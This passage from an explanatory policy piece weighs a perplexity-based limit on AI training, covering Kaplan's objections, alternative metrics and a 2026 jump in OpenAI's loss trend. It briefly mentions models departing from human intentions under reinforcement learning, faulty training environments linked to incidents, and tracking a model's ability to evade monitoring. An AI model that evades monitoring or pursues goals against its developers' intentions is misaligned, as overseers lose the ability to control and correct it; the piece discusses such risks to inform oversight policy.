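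Kaplan's third objection is that limiting the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which its models practise) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another problem from the reply, which is that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

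Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what worries him, but they have the same difficulties as capability tests. Anthropic's index, for instance, is a version of Epoch AI's that uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so an outside regulator could not use the index to enforce a limit without access to those benchmarks.

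### The loss trend changed in 2026

A perplexity limit also relies on an empirical regularity, whose pace changed suddenly in OpenAI's data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The drop of roughly 0.2 from GPT-4o to Pachocki's window would have taken about nine years at the earlier rate, but takes about 15 months at the later one. Companies that had agreed on a limit in 2025 could easily have believed they had years to develop better ways of monitoring their models.

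Researchers disagree about what caused the steep fall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the most likely explanation is a backlog: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its first training stage, and when it solved the problem, two years of research and a large stock of unused compute took effect at about the same time. If so, the fall may not last. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

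General capability indices did not show the same break. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, the relation between loss and capability varies with inference compute, which neither a perplexity limit nor a training-compute threshold measures.
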